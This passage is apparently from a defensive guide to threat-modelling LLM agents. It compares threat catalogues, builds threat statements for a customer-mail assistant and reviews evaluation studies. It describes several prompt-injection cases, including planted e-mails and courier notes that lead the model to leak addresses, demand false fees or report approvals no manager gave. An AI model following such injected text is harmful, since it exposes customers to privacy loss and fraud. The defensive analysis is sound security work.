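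The paper deliberately leaves out defences, because other publications cover them and they change faster than the threats. This is a disadvantage compared with STRIDE, whose categories each point to a family of controls. Shostack does write that the consequences of an injection are limited only by what the model can do, so a careful reader could infer that the company should limit the model's capabilities. In his example, a claimant tells an expense system's model a story about a grandmother who always approved her employees' excesses, and the model approves a stay at the Ritz. A newcomer could not learn from the eight questions that having ordinary code enforce the spending limit is dependable, while filtering out such stories is not.

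### Shostack's comparison of the catalogues

Shostack compares PHANTOM-B with six other tools. Five of his seven ratings are enough to show the pattern. SAIF is Google's Secure AI Framework, and "threat uniqueness" seems to mean how little the entries overlap with each other or with older lists:

| Tool | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Threat uniqueness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Low | Low | High | Low |
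| OWASP Top 10 for LLM | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| ATLAS | High | High | Medium | High |
| Google SAIF | Medium | Low | High | High |
| MAESTRO | Very high | High | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |

These ratings are one person's opinions, and he is rating his own tool. He gives no method and reports no trial in which teams used the different tools. He is open about PHANTOM-B's weakness, though, and SAIF arguably rates better in his table. It matches PHANTOM-B on effort to use and uniqueness, has more detail, and takes only somewhat more effort to learn.

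The MAESTRO row is the least convincing. Shostack did not evaluate MAESTRO's uniqueness, its detail or whom it suits best, yet he rates it the hardest of the seven to learn because, he says, it doesn't follow his own four-question framework. That may make it harder for people who already use his questions, but a team new to threat modelling isn't used to them.

A threat list that avoids overlap with STRIDE suits a team that uses both, because overlapping entries mostly repeat work. A team that uses only the list needs those entries for coverage. If it used PHANTOM-B without STRIDE, it would have only the single question about missing security engineering to cover forged senders and stolen passwords.

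The ratings for effort are easier to accept. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack praises ATLAS for its depth but says such resources don't help a team under pressure to release a product. Eight questions about one model are quicker to go through than 140 techniques.

### The customer's e-mail in each catalogue

Looking up the request for another customer's address shows how coarse or fine the catalogues are, and in which respect:

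| Catalogue | One entry is | Where the e-mail appears | What the team must still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM list | A risk to an application | Prompt injection, excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure | Which outside text can lead to which tool call |
| OWASP, agentic list | A risk to an agent | Agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse | Whose rights the lookup should use |
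| ATLAS | An attacker's technique | Infiltration by e-mail, indirect prompt injection, data theft through a tool | Which checks the attacker meets at each step |
| NIST taxonomy | A class of attack | Indirect prompt injection for privacy compromise, through control of one resource | What the model can do once it has read the text |
| MAESTRO | A threat in a layer or between layers | Input validation attack, agent goal manipulation, tool misuse, data leakage between layers | Which data in each layer comes from strangers |
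| PHANTOM-B | A question | Prompt injection, over-reliance | The path, the harm and the remedy |

The courier company's note with the false demand for a fee shows the difference more clearly. An analyst using PHANTOM-B would find this attack with the same question as the first. OWASP's LLM list again classes it as prompt injection, but with misinformation as the result. In NIST's terms, the attacker's goal changes from privacy compromise to integrity violation. An ATLAS analyst would record a different way in and no data theft.

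The team needs to distinguish the two attacks because limiting the tool runner to the sender's own record stops only the first. To choose between controls, the team has to know that the courier's text arrives in flow 6 and the customer's in flow 1. No published catalogue can contain that information.

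## Combining a catalogue with the diagram without losing detail

The mail assistant's team now has a diagram of where text travels and several catalogues of how text can mislead a model. The two easy ways to combine them both lose the detail the team needs to choose a control.

### 160 lines or one

Checking each of the ten risks in OWASP's catalogue for LLM applications against each of the 16 elements in the assistant's diagram would produce 160 lines. Most would be empty. For example, the employee has no training data to poison, and the mailbox has no instructions to expose. Moia and colleagues point out that researchers have found so many threats that it is hard to identify the ones that apply to a particular design. A team that wrote out all 160 lines would still have to do that work.

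The filled lines have a worse problem than the empty ones because they don't connect the steps of an attack. Prompt injection gets six lines for one e-mail, one each for the mailbox, the application, the model and flows 1, 2 and 4. None of them links the e-mail's arrival in flow 1 to the reply in flow 8, so each can look harmless, as the elements did when the team applied STRIDE to them one at a time. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) argues that an attack like EchoLeak shows up when a reviewer applies STRIDE to its whole route instead.

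The other easy way to lose detail is to write "prompt injection" once for the whole system. The entry is accurate but too broad to act on. The tool runner's developer may assume it concerns the model, while the person who chose the model may assume the supplier is dealing with it. A tester couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed it. Schneider considers such an entry only a starting point, which the team still has to break down into the different ways an injection can spread.

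### A procedure in seven steps

The procedure below is a synthesis of practices that several companies and consultants have published separately. None of them sets out these exact steps.

1. Mark each flow that carries untrusted text, and note who can write that text.
2. List what the model can cause through its tools.
3. Trace each path from untrusted text to an action, including paths on which the text waits in a store and the model reads it later.
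4. Take the cause from a catalogue and the consequence from STRIDE.
5. Write a threat statement with a source, path, action, asset, harm, control, test and owner.
6. Merge statements that share both a path and a control.
7. Run ordinary STRIDE on everything else.

The first three steps adapt an older software security technique, in which an analyst looks for routes from a "source" to a "sink". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes using this technique for ChatGPT. An attacker needs both a source, which is any way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* likewise says that an attacker needs a way to get data into the system and a downstream effect which that data can trigger. NVIDIA says that without a tool that can do something sensitive, the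 main risk from a manipulated model is misinformation, however complicated the system is.

### Treating the model as an attacker

A practice from the security company NCC Group spares the team the hopeless task of predicting, in step 3, which wordings will persuade the model. It comes from David Brauchler (nccdavid), who advised designers to treat a model that handles untrusted data as a potential attacker. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025) turns this advice into an exercise in which designers replace every model in the design with an attacker and see what harm becomes possible. A more precise version replaces a model only when it receives untrusted data.

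For the mail assistant, the team can assume that any text entering at flow 4 can produce any tool call at flow 5, as if the customer who wrote the e-mail were typing the tool calls directly. This one assumption covers everything between the two flows. The team then asks whether the tool runner would look up somebody else for this customer, which an engineer can answer by reading the tool runner's code. It no longer has to work out whether an e-mail could cause the model to request that lookup.

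The person to imagine there is the least trusted author whose text the model has read, following the same rule that lowers the assistant's rights. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* shows how the distrust carries over to later runs. In its example, a malicious product review gets a model to include an instruction in its summary of the reviews. The summary stays in the conversation history, where it can mislead the model again.

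Like NCC Group, Lynch and Harang (2025) tell developers in *From Prompts to Pwns* that attackers can potentially control the model driving an agent. OWASP's 2026 list similarly recommends designing on the assumption that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI more mildly compares the model to a customer service employee who can give refunds. The company trusts the employee but expects some customers to lie, so other software limits how much the employee can refund. This comparison is fairer to a model that resists most attacks, but step 3 stays the same because a limit that stops an attacker also stops an honest employee who has been fooled.

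A company can imagine an attacker in the model's place and still use an agent, even though it would never knowingly give an attacker tools. nccdavid grants that the safest model only takes in data and returns a response, and that such a model is of limited use. He gives the example of a factory where a model shuts down production when it detects a danger to life. An attacker in the model's place could leave the machines running. The factory can keep the model and add a separate mechanism that checks for conditions known to be dangerous and stops the machines whatever the model decides.

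A faulty model could also leave the machines running, and the same mechanism would stop them, so the exercise finds accidents as well as attacks. This works only if the team replaces every model. The more precise version would skip the factory's model if no outsider could write anything it reads.

### Who writes what, and what the model can do with it

For step 1, the team goes through the nine flows and writes down whose text each one can contain:

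| Flow | Whose text it can contain |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The correspondent's |
| 3 | The employee's, and that of anyone whose words the employee pastes in |
| 4 | The developer's, and everything from flows 2, 3 and 7 |
| 5 | The model's, influenced by anyone in flow 4 |
| 6 | That of whoever writes to the customer records |
| 7, 8 and 9 | The model's, the records' authors', or both |

Nearly every flow ends up marked, so the marks alone are of little use. The names help, but flow 6 doesn't have one. The customer records in the diagram have a reader but no writer, which breaks Hernan and colleagues' rule that every store needs both. The team asks around and learns that, besides the company's own staff, a courier company adds delivery notes to the records. It draws the courier as a third outside party and adds flow 10, from the courier to the customer records. Microsoft warns that threat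 modelling works only on the system as it really operates, which may differ from the simplified version in the design documents.

In step 2, the team lists four things the model can do: open a customer record, send an e-mail, tell the employee what it has done, and trigger another run by producing another tool call. Telling the employee needs no tool, but the employee may act on what they read. Microsoft also advises setting boundaries that the system must never cross. Two obvious boundaries for the mail assistant are that it never sends one customer's details to another and never asks anybody for money.

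### Eight pairs of text and action

For step 3, Brauchler uses a matrix with sources along one side and sinks along the other. The mail assistant's matrix has two untrusted authors and four actions:

| Action | With text from the correspondent | With text from the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Open a record | Another customer's record | Another customer's record |
| Send an e-mail | Another customer's details, to the writer | A demand for a false fee, to the customer |
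| Report to the employee | An approval that no manager gave | A delivery that never happened |
| Ask for another run | Endless lookups at the company's expense | The same |

These eight pairs replace most of the 160 lines, and each describes something that could actually happen in this system.

The courier writes the note on Monday, but it has no effect until the customer asks about the parcel on Thursday. The team should look for other places where stored text could affect the assistant later. For example, if the application keeps a single conversation open all day, the first customer's e-mail will still be in the context when the assistant answers the second customer. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of staged attacks by the company's own testers, calls this session context contamination. The testers found it highly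 effective and hard to detect, because neither the planted text nor any later step looks odd by itself. The mail assistant's application can avoid it by starting a fresh context for each message.

Another place is the memory that some assistants keep between sessions, which the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app used. ATLAS lists this technique, memory poisoning, as AML.T0080. According to Microsoft's testers, an attacker needs only one successful injection, which the agent then carries into later sessions. The mail assistant has no memory yet, but if the company adds one, the team will have to put it on the diagram and record who influenced each note.

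### From a pair to a threat statement

Step 4 gives each pair two labels. When the correspondent gets another customer's address, the cause is labelled prompt injection and the consequence is labelled information disclosure. Amazon Web Services' *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* recommends OWASP's list and ATLAS as sources of ideas about what can go wrong, and says the company's customers often tag the resulting threats with a STRIDE category. The team can now choose a control by looking at the path instead of relying on the STRIDE letter, so it doesn't matter much if two analysts choose different letters.

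The catalogue label can also help with audits. Schneider uses a table OWASP published in May 2026 to look up which requirements in AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents, correspond to OWASP's agentic entries. OWASP cautions that the table "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", so meeting a listed requirement doesn't mean the threat is gone. Some useful controls have no matching requirement. Schneider says the threat model is the only document that explains why such a control exists, which could keep it from being removed when somebody later revises the controls to fit the standard.

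Step 5 makes a vague threat specific enough to fix. AWS writes its threats in a fixed pattern, in which a source with certain prerequisites can take an action that leads to an impact on an asset. In one of its examples, someone with access to a public application injects prompts and gets back other patients' healthcare data. The pattern makes people name the source and the asset, but the example leaves out the route from the prompt to the database, so it would fit almost any medical chatbot. AWS treats the steps of an attack as optional. For a language model they should be a required field, because the team can't decide where to put a control without knowing the path.

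Suppose the mail assistant's team first writes, "An attacker could use prompt injection to make the assistant leak customer data." Here is that statement beside its repaired version:

| Field | Vague version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An attacker | Anybody who can e-mail the company |
| Path | Missing | In by flows 1, 2, 4 and 5; the record comes back by flows 6 and 7; out by flows 4, 5 and 8 |
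| Action | Prompt injection | The assistant looks up a different customer and puts the result in its reply |
| Asset | Customer data | The other customer's home address |
| Harm | A leak | A stranger learns where the customer lives |
| Control | Missing | While a message is open, the tool runner opens only the sender's own records |
| Test | Missing | With one customer's message open, send the tool runner a call for another customer's record; it must refuse |
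| Owner | Missing | The tool runner's developer |

The tester bypasses the model and sends the tool call directly, as the imagined attacker at flow 5 would, so the result doesn't depend on sampling. The company can run the test automatically whenever somebody changes the tool runner, much as AWS turns its threat models into automated tests. Testing with real e-mails would be less reliable. OpenAI describes an attack on ChatGPT, reported in 2025, in which an e-mail that reads like ordinary office business tries to get an employee's name and address sent to an outside system. It worked 50% of the time in testing, so a tester who tried it once would have had an even chance of missing it.

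The owner should be able to change the component that contains the control. AWS recommends that the people closest to building and running the application own the threat model, with support from the security team.

### The finished table

Step 6 merges the eight pairs into four statements. The correspondent's first two pairs are one attack, because opening another customer's record does the sender little good until the reply goes out, and the same control stops both. All four of the courier's pairs start with a note that passes through flows 10, 6 and 7, so a control that keeps the note from the model removes all four.

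Step 7 applies ordinary STRIDE again. The courier and flow 10 add five entries to the original 55. Most of the 60 lead to routine work such as encrypting connections, which can stay in an ordinary task list, but the forged sender entry deserves a full statement because the first control relies on knowing who wrote the message. The sixth statement has no attacker, which fits lecture slides from UT Austin noting that an accident, such as an out-of-date file, can also be the source of a harmful action.

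| | Source and path | Action and harm | Cause; consequence | Control | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any correspondent, by e-mail: flows 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, then 4, 5, 8 | The reply gives the writer another customer's home address | Prompt injection; information disclosure | The tool runner opens only the sender's own records | Request another customer's record: refused | Tool runner's developer |
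| 2 | Someone at the courier, by a stored note: flows 10, 6, 7, 4, 5, 8 | The reply demands a false fee, and the customer loses money | Prompt injection; spoofing | The courier's text reaches the model only as a choice from a fixed list | Write free text in a note: none of it appears in flow 7 | Records administrator |
| 3 | Any correspondent, by e-mail: flows 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | The assistant reports an approval that no manager gave, and the company loses money on a refund | Prompt injection; spoofing | The employee confirms approvals with the manager; the application shows the actual tool calls beside the summary | Send 300 e-mails with false approvals: the summary repeats them as fact no more often than an agreed limit | Head of customer service |
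| 4 | Any correspondent, by e-mail: flows 1, 2, then 4, 5, 6, 7 repeatedly | The assistant keeps looking things up, which costs money and delays other customers | Unbounded consumption; denial of service | The application stops after ten tool calls for one message | Replace the model with a program that always requests another lookup: it stops after ten | Application's developer |
| 5 | Someone posing as a customer who wants the reply at another address: flows 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, then 4, 5, 8 | A stranger learns what the customer ordered and when it will arrive | No AI cause; spoofing | The mail filter checks the sender's domain; the tool runner replies only to the address on file | Send a forged message with a different reply address: nothing goes there | Mail administrator |
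| 6 | Nobody; flows 6, 7, 4, 5, 8 | The assistant gives a wrong delivery date, and the customer loses a day's work | Misinformation; no STRIDE letter | Code copies the date from the record and blocks any other date | Have the model's draft contain a wrong date: it doesn't go out | Reply tool's developer |

Statements 1 and 5 follow the same flows, but neither statement's control stops the attack in the other, so merging them would hide one of the attacks.

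The control in statement 2 comes from Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* and resembles CaMeL's check that an order number has the right form. The courier could choose "left with a neighbour" but couldn't demand a fee, and a dishonest courier could at worst choose the wrong status. However, the customer won't learn which neighbour has the parcel.

In statement 5, the tool runner fills in the recipient's address itself. NCC Group recommends this whenever possible for details such as which user an operation concerns, because the model can't get those details wrong if it doesn't supply them.

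AWS suggests at least one preventive control and one detective control for each threat. All the controls in the table are preventive. The missing log of tool calls would help detect the threats in several statements, because it would show refused lookups (1), messages that reached the limit of ten calls (4), and attempts to send a reply to an unknown address (5). AWS recommends using this kind of overlap to set priorities, so the team should probably build the log early.

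Statement 3 is the weakest of the six because it depends on a person. Microsoft's testers exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure, partly by wearing people down with requests. Microsoft therefore advises building approval prompts from the underlying tool calls, not from the agent's description of them, so the application shows the actual calls beside the summary. This only helps with actions the assistant took. If the summary claims that a manager approved a refund, there is no tool call to check that claim against.

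### Where the procedure runs out

The number of paths grows quickly. An agent with two tools can make ten tool calls in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, and an agent with three tools can make them in 3¹⁰ = 59,049. NVIDIA considers it generally impractical to list every path in advance for an agent that decides its own steps, as the mail assistant does. It suggests marking a task as tainted once untrusted text has entered it, and from then on either blocking sensitive tools or asking a person before using them.

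The matrix grows more slowly. A third untrusted author and a fifth action would bring it from eight pairs to fifteen. But a team that looks at single actions can miss harm that builds up over several of them. Microsoft's testers got past human approval with chains in which no single step clearly needed review, although the combined result did. If the company lets the assistant grant refunds of up to £10, the tool runner could enforce that limit on every refund and still let one customer collect thirty refunds. The team would have to write the control for the customer's total.

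Memory causes a different difficulty, because if the assistant keeps notes, a correspondent whose text influenced a note may affect tasks unrelated to their own e-mail. The matrix would still have the same two authors, but the team could no longer tell from the open message which author had influenced the model.

Catalogues also go out of date. Microsoft published its list of agent failures in April 2025 and added seven more about a year later. Schneider found that OWASP's table for AIUC-1 refers to a requirement since retired from that standard. Apart from its catalogue label, a threat statement stays current longer because it describes the company's own system, so it needs revising mainly when that system changes. AWS recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a review, such as a new feature that alters the data flows.

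A new edition doesn't mean starting again. Microsoft's advice is to take each failure and ask whether it can occur in your system and under what conditions. For the mail assistant, the seven new ones come out like this:

- Three don't apply as long as the assistant works alone, uses only the company's own tools and doesn't operate a screen: trust between agents, abuse of plugins, and attacks through what an agent sees.
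- Supply chain compromise mostly concerns tools and prompts from outside, which the company doesn't use.
- Goal hijacking is already in statement 1, and a fresh context for each message deals with session contamination.
- Capability disclosure is close to OWASP's hidden context exposure, but it also covers how the assistant's approvals work. Microsoft's testers often got such details just by asking.

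Capability disclosure matters less here because statements 1 and 4 are tested against an attacker who can already make any tool call. Learning a tool's name gives that attacker nothing extra. But knowing the name could help someone write a more convincing false approval, which is another reason to worry about statement 3.

Statement 3 is also the only one whose test has a pass rate, and somebody has to choose the threshold. If none of the 300 e-mails succeeds, the team can be 95% confident that the true success rate for e-mails like these is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 e-mails with no successes. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how much a false approval costs and how many people try. If 500 e-mails a year claimed a false approval, 1% of them succeeded and each success cost £80, the company would lose £400 a year, which it might well accept. At £8,000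 each, it would lose £40,000.

A tester can measure the rate but has no basis for choosing the limit. The head of customer service is better placed to choose it because they answer for the refunds, and they should do so before seeing the results so that the model's score doesn't influence the limit. The company could also avoid the choice by having its payment system refuse any refund that a manager hasn't personally approved in that system. A tester could then check the control by attempting one refund without approval.

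## What tests of these methods have found

A tester can show that the tool runner refuses a forbidden lookup, but that test can't reveal an attack the team never listed. Finding out how many threats a method misses requires comparing its results with an expert's list or with known flaws. Researchers have done this for plain STRIDE and for some AI methods, though the AI studies mostly used fewer people and weaker standards for comparison.

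### How much students missed with STRIDE

In 2015, sixteen years after STRIDE was introduced, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen published *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, which they believed was the first study of STRIDE's cost and effectiveness. They had 57 master's students, in teams of three to five, analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers. Ten teams took part in the first two years, and four more in the third year analysed a version with login and permission checks.

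Two of the researchers decided which threats applied to the system, using twelve threat trees from a Microsoft book. They then calculated two scores for each team:

precision = correct threats / (correct + incorrect threats)

recall = correct threats / (correct + missed threats)

In the first two years, teams listed an average of 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall 0.36, so most of the threats they listed were correct, but they missed almost two thirds of those they should have found. Each team spent an average of 25.1 hours on the work. Excluding the time for writing it up, they spent about 33 minutes per correct threat. In the third year, recall was 0.31.

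The teams' results varied widely. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. A company can't treat a team's confidence in its list of threats as evidence that the list is complete.

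A second team would probably catch some threats the first missed, because in the two categories with the most misses, the researchers found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. If two teams each miss 64% of threats, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses, together they miss about 41% (0.64 × 0.64).

That wouldn't help with a threat that neither team has heard of. The study couldn't measure such threats either, because the researchers counted a threat as missed only if it was in the trees. A team could score a perfect recall of 1 on the mail assistant without noticing that an e-mail can steer the model. The recall of 0.36 measures only how well beginners use STRIDE's own material.

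### Three AI methods on a system that reads e-mail

In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues published a comparison of three AI methods on a real system. Their literature search, from June 2025, found 337 papers. Titles and abstracts narrowed these to 137, and full texts to eight. The search was too early to include ASTRIDE, the 2026 STRIDE-AI or PHANTOM-B. Of the eight methods, the researchers chose three meant for generative AI:

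- A STRIDE-based method from Gülen, Tuna and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework*. They wrote it for AI services in future 6G mobile networks, so "the 6G method" will do as a name.
- ADMIn, from Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, which sorts attacks by whether they target the data, the model or its inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI, a tool from von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. The user draws the system with special symbols for things like prompts and training data, and the tool looks up threats to each one in ATLAS and other catalogues.

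The system belongs to a small company and turns customers' e-mails and PDF attachments into market reports. It has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. STRIDE's per-element table would produce 166 entries for it, three times as many as for the mail assistant. The researchers examined only the four processes that use a language model and the flows in and out of them.

One study compared the threats each method identified with the ten entries in OWASP's 2025 list of LLM risks. One entry, on vector and embedding weaknesses, didn't apply.

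| OWASP entry | 6G method | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Sensitive information disclosure | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Data and model poisoning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Unbounded consumption | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Supply chain | | | |
| Improper output handling | | | |
| Excessive agency | | | |
| System prompt leakage | | | |
| Misinformation | | | |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found prompt injection in all four processes. The 6G method, the only one of the three built around STRIDE, didn't list it.

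That miss may be partly a matter of naming. The 6G method lists evasion, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe as manipulating outside input to change a model's behaviour or get around the intended processing. An instruction hidden in a customer's PDF would fit that description fairly well. The 6G method doesn't explicitly list poisoned data, but the researchers accepted that an analyst could record it as tampering. If they had been as lenient about evasion, all three methods would have scored four out of nine.

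The name "evasion" may still mislead newcomers, who will probably think of spam that slips past a filter rather than an e-mail that gives the model instructions. The method was also written for mobile networks, so its result shows little about what a careful team would find with STRIDE's original six categories.

The five empty rows are more worrying. For the mail assistant, the excessive agency entry led the team to recheck permissions in the tool runner. A team using ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI would learn that an e-mail can mislead the model, but neither method would prompt the team to ask what the misled model can do.

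These results all come from one system, and the researchers themselves decided which threat matched which OWASP entry. They acknowledge both limits and say they left an entry blank when the match was unclear. Comparing against OWASP entries may also have favoured ThreatFinderAI, which draws on another OWASP catalogue, the AI Exchange.

### What seven developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the three methods on seven points, such as whether each found important threats and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven. But the developers had only read a report on the methods and their results, including how much of OWASP's list each had covered. They hadn't used any of the methods, so their effort ratings are guesses, and their usefulness ratings may reflect the coverage results.

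The developers' comments are more informative. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have caught data leakage through cloud services on its own. The team works on a system that feeds customers' e-mails to a language model, which suggests that even developers of such systems may need the threat explained to them. But nobody had asked them to analyse the system with plain STRIDE first, and they might have found more that way than they expected.

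The developers also wanted checklists, a short training session, clear owners for threats and a link to their task-tracking software. A threat statement with a named owner and a test would meet part of that request.

### How the inventors tested their own methods

Kumar and colleagues tried ADMIn on two real applications with the developers' help. One identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photos, and the other finds potholes. Both take only images, so prompt injection didn't apply. The paper that introduced ADMIn therefore didn't test the entry for prompt injection, which set ADMIn apart from the 6G method in 2026.

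In the evaluation of ThreatFinderAI, four experts first listed 44 threats to a healthcare platform. Seven people with no cybersecurity background then used the tool on the same platform, and the experts judged the results. Four of the seven, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, found every relevant threat.

The tool's catalogue held 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list, so a participant who accepted every suggestion would have achieved perfect recall while also including 52 threats the experts hadn't listed. Von der Assen and colleagues say that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but they don't report how many the participants kept. No comparison group used plain STRIDE or just a printed copy of the catalogue, so the experiment can't show how much the tool itself contributed.

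Another test of ThreatFinderAI involved a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The firm's main goal was to keep customer data confidential. The tool suggested six threats to that data. The architect excluded those that arise only during model development, which left three: leaks through the prompt, leaks through the output, and theft from the customer database.

The analysis gave little attention to the case files, which came from another company and so weren't critical for the firm to protect. But the model would read those files, and an outsider could hide an instruction in one. An approach that starts with valuable assets can easily miss text that is worth nothing to the firm but can still steer the model. The damage would have been limited, since an adviser was going to check every letter.

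ASTRIDE has the least informative evaluation of these methods. Bandara and colleagues set aside a sixth of their generated diagrams for testing, which would have been enough to calculate precision and recall, but they report neither. They show that the models' errors fell during training and give a few examples of output from before and after it. In one example, a model identified only prompt injection before training, but also identified context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation afterwards. The error on diagrams held back from training was up to three times the error on the training diagrams, which they take as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had partly memorised its examples. They conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, which may be true, but a few examples aren't enough to establish it.

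### A STRIDE tool against known flaws

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It checked threat modeling results against two applications that programmers had deliberately filled with flaws for security training. AzureGoat, a web application running on Microsoft's cloud, had 7 known flaws. VulnBank, a mock bank with an AI customer support feature, had 63, of which 10 involved the AI.

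They gave descriptions of both applications to two tools. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool generates STRIDE threats from a diagram. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, has GPT-5 write the threats using STRIDE, ATLAS, OWASP's lists and other catalogues. An expert then marked a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

Microsoft's tool covered 4 of the 7 flaws in AzureGoat and 35 of the 63 in VulnBank, but none of the 10 AI flaws. ThreMoLIA covered all 7 in AzureGoat. In VulnBank it covered 46 from the diagram alone, and 58 when Adamov and colleagues gave it more documents and merged two sets of results. Its best results included all 10 AI flaws.

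Microsoft's tool covered none of VulnBank's ten AI flaws, which is the clearest evidence so far that a STRIDE tool with no AI threats in its library will miss them. It's less clear from the comparison how much adding an AI catalogue to STRIDE helps. The merged ThreMoLIA result covered 23 more VulnBank flaws than Microsoft's tool, but 13 of those had nothing to do with AI. GPT-5 evidently helped with ordinary threats too, so the catalogues can't account for the whole difference. Microsoft's tool also works without human judgement, and a person considering elevation of privilege at the chatbot might have thought of a threat the tool missed.

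Adamov and colleagues didn't count useless entries. They rightly argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, but their measure rewards a tool for listing as much as possible. The 160 lines from checking every OWASP risk against every element of the mail assistant could score very well. They plan to report precision separately. They also built one of the two tools, and the applications may have been in GPT-5's training data, although they changed the names to reduce that risk.

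Language models look much weaker when their work is compared with an expert's. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 threat models from six tools and found that the tools were particularly poor at identifying the threats that experts find. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because training applications tend to contain the well-known kinds of flaw that a catalogue lists, while an expert may notice something peculiar to one design.

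### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment in which people use plain STRIDE and an AI version of it on the same system. Such experiments are possible, since *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated one for ordinary software.

The mail assistant would make a suitable test system. The organisers could build a working copy with ten ordinary flaws and ten AI flaws, and exploit each one to confirm that it is real. They should take the AI flaws from reported incidents rather than from a catalogue that some of the teams will use, or those teams would already have the answers.

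The organisers would match teams by experience, then randomly assign them to plain STRIDE, STRIDE with OWASP's list, or STRIDE with ASTRIDE's seventh category. Every team would get the same diagram, amount of training and time limit. With limited time, a team that spends an afternoon reading about prompt injection may overlook an ordinary threat such as a forged sender address, so the system needs to include ordinary flaws as well.

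Graders would then count three things without knowing which group a team belonged to:

- known flaws that the team found;
- useless entries, meaning those that match no known flaw and that an engineer can't turn into a working attack;
- flaws for which the team's proposed control stops the attack once somebody builds it.

The third count would distinguish a team that wrote "prompt injection: filter the input" from one that limited the tool runner to the sender's own records. None of the studies of AI methods measured that count.

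Recruiting enough teams would be very difficult. Recall in the 2015 study had a standard deviation of 0.25, so the organisers would need about 25 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 in recall. With three groups and four people to a team, they would need 300 people, whereas Scandariato and colleagues had 57 over three years. A study of one threat could be much smaller if the effect is large. If one in ten plain STRIDE teams found the e-mail attack and eight in ten teams with OWASP's list did, ten teams in each group would probably be enough.

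The organisers would also have to ask participants beforehand what they know about prompt injection, because a team that has read about EchoLeak may find the attack whichever method it uses. Such teams are probably becoming more common every year.
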